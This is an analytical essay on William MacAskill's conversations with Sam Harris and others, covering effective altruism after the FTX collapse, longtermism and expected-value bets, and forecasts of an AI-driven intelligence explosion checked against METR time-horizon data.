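There were faint warning signs in 2022 too. In September MacAskill heard that Bankman-Fried was looking for money in Saudi Arabia, and he asked Singh whether FTX was in trouble. Singh said it wasn't, although the company's leaders had found the shortfall about three months earlier.

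MacAskill did not need proof of fraud to keep his distance from Bankman-Fried. The complaints in 2017 were about recklessness and poor management, much the same faults he now blames for the collapse. They were a good reason not to advise Bankman-Fried's foundation, or at least to ask harder questions first. It is hard to blame MacAskill for missing the fraud itself, which professional investors and most of FTX's own staff also missed.

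Many listeners thought Harris was too easy on MacAskill. Stuart Buck, a commenter in the forum thread, wanted Harris to ask about the luxury in which FTX's leaders lived and about MacAskill's contact with Elon Musk, which might have led Bankman-Fried to put billions of dollars into buying Twitter. Another listener complained that the two men spoke abstractly and ignored the evidence from court.

Harris did raise some doubts. He noted that $100 million from someone with $30 billion is like $100,000 from someone with $30 million. MacAskill reasonably replied that nearly all of Bankman-Fried's wealth was in FTX shares, which he could not easily sell. Harris also asked whether there had been early signs of bad character. MacAskill did not mention the 2017 dispute in his reply, and Harris did not bring it up. Greenberg asked about it two weeks later and got a fuller account, so the criticism of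 Harris seems fair.

### Two bets

Harris used a coin toss to show the problem with naively following expected value. Heads pays $1 million and tails costs $100,000, so each toss is worth $450,000 on average (0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $100,000). But someone who has only $100,000 has an even chance of losing everything on the first toss.

Nearly all the risk is in that first toss. A player who wins it has $1.1 million, and even if they kept playing forever, their chance of going broke would be only about 1 in 2,000. The coin is therefore a good bet for anyone who can afford to lose a few times.

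In an interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about a more dangerous bet, in which each round has a 51% chance of doubling everything of value in the world and a 49% chance of destroying it all. Bankman-Fried was willing to keep playing. Each round raises expected value by 2%, so ten rounds raise it by about 22%. But the chance of winning all ten is 0.51^10, or about 0.12%, and a single loss leaves nothing. The average rises only because the rare winner ends up with 1,024 times the original stake. Here the danger never shrinks, because the player stakes everything each time. A gambler who wanted the fastest long-run growth at these odds would stake only 2% of their money on each round.

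There is a respectable argument that donors should take more risk than other people, because a second million dollars improves a rich person's life less than the first did, while a second million spent on bed nets protects about as many children as the first. MacAskill told Harris that this argument is weaker for longtermism than for global health, because global health charities can absorb huge sums without becoming much less effective. A longtermist donor should therefore be more cautious with money. That seems right, but the argument applies only to the donor's own money. FTX's customers had not agreed to any bet, and for many of them, losing their savings was a disaster that an equal gain could not have offset.

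### Whether the ends justify the means

Harris worried that longtermism makes this sort of reasoning more tempting. If a decision could affect humanity's survival and trillions of future lives, almost any wrong can look small by comparison.

MacAskill replied that present problems are big enough to create the same temptation. Hundreds of millions of people live in extreme poverty, tens of billions of animals suffer in factory farms, and a few animal activists have turned to violence. MacAskill told Harris (2026), in *EA, AI, and the End of Work*, that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000. At that price, the $8 billion missing from FTX could save roughly 1.6 million lives, which supports his point that someone could try to justify theft without appealing to the far future.

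But longtermism makes the excuse larger and harder to check. If 80 trillion people are still to come, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth 80 million lives in expectation. Nobody could show that the money hadn't reduced the risk by that much. MacAskill is right that the temptation has other sources, but that doesn't rule out Harris's worry that longtermism adds to it.

MacAskill also said that EA's leaders had always taught that the ends do not justify the means. Even a pure consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, has reason to follow tested moral rules, because people calculate badly and broken trust does lasting harm. Years before FTX, someone in an online group shared an essay making this argument, and Bankman-Fried replied that everyone already knew it. MacAskill told the story to show that EA had not taught Bankman-Fried otherwise. But the teaching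 gave little protection, since Bankman-Fried knew the rule and broke it.

### Whether longtermism neglects present suffering

Harris also objected that longtermism can make present suffering seem unimportant, because a billion people in misery today count for almost nothing compared with the trillions who may one day exist.

MacAskill answered that his book defends only weak longtermism. He again named 1% of resources as a target, this time for rich countries. He called it "a very bad way of thinking" to dismiss a present catastrophe because of some good a trillion years away, and said such thinking has a poor record.

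This is a good answer as government policy, since it leaves 99% of resources for everything else. It is less helpful to a donor with $5,000 who must choose between bed nets and research on existential risk. It also doesn't explain why the priority should stop at 1%. If future people count equally and there are trillions of them, spending much more seems justified. MacAskill stops short because of moral uncertainty, which is a sensible reason but doesn't justify any particular figure. In practice, MacAskill told Harris in 2026, most of the philanthropic money EA directs still goes to global health and development.

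### What EA lost and how far it has recovered

When FTX collapsed, MacAskill put the chance that the EA movement would die at about 20%. Its reputation suffered badly, and people inside it began to wonder who else they should not have trusted. MacAskill considered giving up on EA. The charity Effective Ventures, where he was a board member, had hired a law firm to investigate its links with FTX. The firm did not want board members to speak in public, so at first he could not explain his own part. He had also advised Bankman-Fried's foundation and was EA's best-known spokesman, and he came to think that no one should combine these three roles.

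He has since left the boards of the main EA organisations. Several of them have new leaders, and some projects have been splitting off into separate legal entities. These changes make the movement less dependent on a few people at the top, but they do less to reduce its dependence on a few very rich donors, which one listener in the forum thread saw as the continuing danger.

MacAskill still defends earning to give. He told Mounk, in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, that it is the best path for a minority of people, and that those who earn very large salaries should consider giving away half or more. Mounk mainly worried that a 22-year-old idealist who goes to Wall Street will come to want what everyone else there wants. If MacAskill is right about Bankman-Fried, success can also ruin a person's judgement while leaving their aims intact.

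Harris had long had reservations about the EA community, which he found too online and, at its fringes, somewhat cult-like. But he thought the scandal did not undermine its principles, and he was angry at wealthy cynics who treated it as proof that all altruism is fake. MacAskill agreed about the principles. He said that more than 9,000 people had taken the 10% pledge and that nothing Bankman-Fried did made their donations less useful.

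In March 2026 MacAskill gave Harris figures that suggest a strong recovery. The money going to effective charities had grown by about 50% in a year, to nearly $2 billion, and the number of people taking the pledge had grown by 20–30%. About 1,200 of the pledges came from Harris's audience, whose donations had passed $30 million. That would save about 6,000 lives at $5,000 each if all of it went to the best global health charities.

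These are MacAskill's own estimates, though some can be checked against each other. He credited donations through the charity evaluator GiveWell with saving more than 340,000 lives, which at $5,000 each would have cost $1.7 billion. Two years earlier he had said that GiveWell had moved over $2 billion, so the figures are at least similar in size. They measure donations, but not trust or how much more people would have given if FTX had never collapsed. MacAskill said that EA is now a little less in the public eye.

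## How AI moved from a distant risk to a near one, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, Harris and MacAskill discussed AI for a few minutes in *Sam Bankman-Fried & Effective Altruism*, a Making Sense episode about FTX. MacAskill said that critics within EA had found a real fault in *What We Owe the Future*. They thought he had misjudged how near the danger from AI was, and that it would come within a decade or two at most. They also thought the danger was large enough to be a top priority for anyone who cared only about the eight billion people now alive. MacAskill said that events since 2022 had increasingly supported their view, and that he now worried about very fast advances within five to ten years.

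This concession makes longtermism less important in practice, but no less true. In 2022, MacAskill had found it a suspicious coincidence that the best work for the next century would also be the best for the long term. He was now close to accepting that coincidence in the case of AI safety.

MacAskill explained the change more fully to 80,000 Hours in 2025. He had once argued that we are unlikely to live at the most important time in history, partly because technology had advanced at a steady rate for a century. He then compared this kind of reasoning with forecasts based on the details of a particular technology or epidemic, and thought the detailed forecasts had done better on COVID-19, solar power and AI. By 2025 he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He admitted that he had kept no formal score and that superforecasters, people with proven records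 of accurate prediction, did not share many of his views. Without a score it is easy to remember only the successes, so the comparison is weak evidence. His better evidence was that AI models were already doing fairly well on tests of machine-learning research.

### Five centuries in three years

In 2024, Harris asked MacAskill whether he worried more about unaligned AGI or about people misusing AI. MacAskill said he worried about both, but was optimistic about alignment. He thought it very likely that either alignment would turn out to be easy, a big effort would solve it, or people would notice it was unsolved and hold AI back until they solved it.

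MacAskill's larger worry was the speed of change. He asked Harris to imagine all the technology and ideas of the next five centuries arriving in three years. Governments would have to deal with new weapons of mass destruction and with AI systems more persuasive than the best lawyers and politicians. One person could control an automated army and police force. People would also have created digital beings that might deserve rights. He thought that by default humanity would not handle this well.

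That makes his optimism about alignment harder to accept. To hold AI back, governments would have to recognise a technical failure and agree on controls in the same few years when he expects events to overwhelm them.

### The feedback loop

MacAskill expects such speed because of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability once AI does the research that improves AI. The British statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument for this in 1965 (MacAskill dated it to the 1950s). Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still.

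A loop like this does not have to accelerate, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI capability first doubles in 12 months. If each further doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, capability can double any number of times within five years, until it reaches some physical limit. If each takes 20% longer, progress slows down even though AI is doing the research. MacAskill told Harris that studies of how much AI improves for a given increase in research suggested that the argument for acceleration worked.

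He and Fin Moorhouse, a colleague at the research group Forethought, made the case at length in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. The growth in AI comes from several sources:

- Developers have used about 4.5 times as much computation each year to train notable frontier models.
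- Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year.
- Improvements after the main training, such as teaching a model to use tools, are worth roughly another factor of three, by an informal estimate from the AI company Anthropic.

Multiplied together, these come to about 40 a year, which MacAskill and Moorhouse state cautiously as more than 30.

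AI labour can grow this fast for years with little effect on total research, then quickly make up most of it. Suppose human researchers supply 100 units of effort, growing by 4% a year, and AI supplies one unit, growing tenfold each year. Total effort goes from 101 to 114 after one year, 208 after two and 1,112 after three. But a thirtyfold gain in training does not necessarily produce thirty times as much useful research, and growth in computing power depends on money, chips and electricity.

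MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. This is a tenfold speed-up, far below the 167-fold one MacAskill described to Harris, although he told 80,000 Hours that even a thousand years of progress in a decade was possible. To illustrate a tenfold speed-up, they compress the century after 1925 into ten years. The Manhattan Project then begins three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier. The effect would be the same if technology advanced at its historical rate but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

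They do not think aligned superintelligence could deal with all of this for us, because some problems will arrive before it does and some solutions are possible only beforehand. For example, countries may agree to share power while none of them knows who will come out ahead.

### Limits on computing power and experiments

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and hiring more researchers does not supply more computers. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu describe this problem using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily research labour can replace computing power. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can largely make up for scarce computing power, but if it is below 1, each is of limited use without the other.

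In a standard production formula that gives labour and computing power equal weight, increasing labour a hundredfold while computing power stays fixed raises research output about thirtyfold if the elasticity is 2. If the elasticity is 0.5, output does not quite double, and even unlimited labour could not more than double it. Some models of the intelligence explosion leave this problem aside. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for instance, covers the conditions under which AI labour can replace human labour, but not whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop the process.

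The best recent evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

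Tom Davidson, whose AGI forecast MacAskill had cited in 2022, thinks a doubling refutes the strictest view of the bottleneck, which holds that extra labour hardly helps unless computing power speeds up too. But in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026), he adds that computing power could still become the limit later and calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". Even without one, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster, which he thinks is already more than we can handle.

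Outside AI research, the need for experiments on people and physical things also limits progress. MacAskill agrees that mathematics and computer science would speed up much more than drug development, which needs human trials and regulators' approval. His example is nutrition, where an ideal trial of how childhood diet affects lifespan would take 70 years. A century of progress in a decade would therefore be uneven, with many new theorems and much new software but perhaps few approved drugs. This does not remove his worry, because weapons and surveillance software may not have to wait for a regulator.

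MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he would prefer to slow the explosion down. He suggested that around 10% a year, similar to China at its fastest, would be a good rate of economic growth.

### From surviving to flourishing

Part of MacAskill's case in the *Better Futures* essays of August 2025 is that if AI risk matters to everyone alive today, longtermists may do more good by working on problems that self-interest will not solve. He distinguishes Surviving, the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, from Flourishing, the value of the future if we avoid that loss, as a share of the best we could feasibly achieve.

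He illustrates this with numbers close to his own views: an 80% chance that we survive, and a future only 10% as good as it could be if we do. Guaranteeing survival would then add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making the future as good as possible, without changing the chance of survival, would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

The factor of 36 depends almost entirely on the assumption that survivors can expect only 10% of the best feasible value. If they could expect 90%, guaranteeing survival would add 18 percentage points and perfecting the future only 8. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore have to show that a near-best future is a small target, which they compare to an island that a ship could easily miss. One of their reasons is that a society can seem wonderful while committing a moral catastrophe without noticing. The calculation also compares complete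 solutions, which nobody can deliver. MacAskill calls the difficulty of improving Flourishing the strongest argument against his view, and claims only that work on Flourishing and work on survival are roughly similar in priority.

The essays also extend MacAskill's account of lock-in beyond fixed values to "persistent path-dependence", in which early events go on shaping the future. He argues that this is likely to happen soon. The broader claim is easier to defend than one about fixed values, because the first rules for owning resources in space could shape later history even if values kept changing. His remedies include preventing autocracy after AGI, settling the rights of AI systems, and making commitments explicitly temporary. Temporary commitments partly avoid the paradox in his earlier idea of permanently locking in open debate, though somebody still has to make sure they expire.

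MacAskill's aim is now "viatopia", a state from which society can steer itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they are. He no longer tries to describe the ideal society. In a viatopia, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions after careful reflection. The idea is close to the morally exploratory world he described in *What We Owe the Future*.

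### The conversation of March 2026

When Harris spoke to MacAskill again on 30 March 2026, both were surprised at how fast AI had advanced. Harris recalled a TED talk he gave ten years earlier, in which he assumed for the sake of argument that advanced AI was 50 years away. He knew of nobody who still talked about a 50-year timeline. When MacAskill wrote *Doing Good Better*, he regarded advanced AI as science fiction, something for perhaps the year 2100.

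He also thought the quality of the evidence had changed. A decade earlier, people reasoned abstractly about how intelligent agents would behave, but researchers can now run experiments on real systems. He said the "really scary point" would come when AI could automate AI research.

Only the first half hour of the episode is free, and Harris left most of the AI discussion for the paywalled part. His published topic list includes the intelligence explosion, concentrated AI power and what a post-scarcity world might look like. MacAskill's comments on these topics are not public, but he had written about all three the year before.

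*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns of a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and chip production spread across democratic countries, and they want many parties to keep access to the best AI. This would make it harder for one group to dominate, but also harder to slow everyone down, which MacAskill also wants to do.

The same paper suggests that AI could give everyone a standard of living that today's billionaires would envy. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill thinks that a society like ours, but without its worst faults and with plenty of everything we now want, might be only slightly better than today's world when compared with the best that is feasible. He made a similar point in the free half hour, after Harris complained that talk about ethics is mostly about preventing suffering. People of the future, he said, may pity us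 for goods we never knew, as we would pity a society without love.

### Testing MacAskill's forecast

MacAskill also made a testable forecast in the free part. He said AI could do software tasks that take a person a few hours, and that the length of task it could handle was doubling every four to six months. He suggested that in a year AI might do tasks that take a person a week, and a year after that, tasks that take a month.

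He was using METR's "time horizon", which is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. If "a few hours" means 4 and a working week is 40, his forecast requires a tenfold increase, or 3.3 doublings. At his doubling rate that takes 13 to 20 months, so his figures did not quite support his forecast. His second step, from a week to a month, needs about two doublings, or 8 to 12 months.

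But his starting figure was too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published three weeks before the episode, reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had expected the best model to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. The table shows how many months it would take to reach 40 hours from each starting point.

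| Starting time horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4 months | Every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours (MacAskill, March 2026) | 12 | 13 | 20 |
| 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026) | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| 27 hours (METR, November 2026) | 2 | 2 | 3 |

At any of these rates, successors to the 27-hour models would be able to complete tasks as long as a working week before the end of March 2027, and MacAskill's forecast would come true. It may already have come true. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take about a week.

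The November figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and mostly estimated how long people would need for them. The previous set had few hard tasks left. Even after METR (2026) enlarged it in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about human times changes the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. If that applied to the new tasks, a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The trend is therefore more reliable than the estimated date on which AI passes 40 hours.

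Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that a tenfold increase in time horizon is not equally hard at every length. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the early growth was therefore relatively easy, which is a reason to be cautious about extending the long-run trend.

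It is also uncertain how far success on these tests carries over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real tasks that their models complete 80% of the time. Faisal reports his results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, while extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. These figures are not directly comparable with the 27 hours, because an 80% success rate is a stricter standard than 50%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

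Judgement matters most for the scary point, because AI research involves choosing which questions to pursue. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests good enough to use. However, the best model was "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is a setback for MacAskill's hope that AI will speed up moral reflection as much as science.

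### What EA can measure

In 2026, Harris disagreed with MacAskill mainly because he worried that EA's preference for measurable results leads it to overlook political problems that could do more damage than any disease. He thought that friendly interviews on popular podcasts had helped Donald Trump win a close election in 2024, and that preventing this might have been worth more than anything GiveWell recommends. As an example of the harm, he took an estimate of the deaths that cuts to foreign aid would cause and divided it by ten to be safe, which still left 1.4 million.

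At $5,000 a life, saving that many people through the best charities would cost $7 billion. A project with even a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing the cuts would be worth $7 million. So Harris is right that a result can be important without being measurable. But it is hard to know whether a project has that chance. He identified the podcasts after the election, when it was easier to see what might have mattered. Political opponents would also have spent money on the other side.

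The free part ends with Harris's question, so MacAskill's direct answer is not public. He had told Mounk that donors can do more good by funding work that is hard to measure than by saving lives for a few thousand dollars each. EA's work on AI risk is an obvious example, since nobody can count the catastrophes it prevents. Harris's criticism therefore applies better to charity evaluators than to the whole movement. MacAskill and Moorhouse also recommend AI tools for making better collective decisions. This is closer to Harris's concern than bed nets are, though it avoids party politics.

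### Digital minds and the Quakers

Harris also feared that EA drives people away when its members worry about shrimp or the feelings of computer chips. He did not deny that digital minds might suffer, but he doubted that even the Dalai Lama could shed a tear for them. He thought many people, if asked to care about such things, would give up on ethics and look after their own families.

MacAskill said the argument about shrimp had not convinced him either, but he wanted to protect the kind of inquiry that produces such arguments. He gave the example of the early Quakers, who helped start the British campaign against slavery. Their contemporaries laughed at the idea that owning slaves could be wrong, and found the pacifism and vegetarianism of many of these Quakers just as absurd. MacAskill calls such people "moral weirdos" and thinks much moral progress began with them. Harris recalled a similar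 case, in which followers of Descartes cut open living dogs because they believed animals felt no pain.

The Quakers' example shows that ridicule is poor evidence against a moral idea, though not that ridiculed ideas are usually right, since we remember the eccentrics who were later vindicated and forget most of the others. MacAskill needs only the first point, because he is defending the inquiry and not any particular conclusion. If AI systems may soon number in the trillions, as he expects, it is worth finding out whether they can suffer before laws and business habits settle how people treat them.

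MacAskill answered Harris's worry about publicity by suggesting that some groups can build broad coalitions while others explore strange ideas. He does not mind if people take up effective giving and reject the EA label. That split may work for organisations, but it is harder for him, because he is both the movement's best-known advocate for giving and one of the people asking what we might owe to machines.
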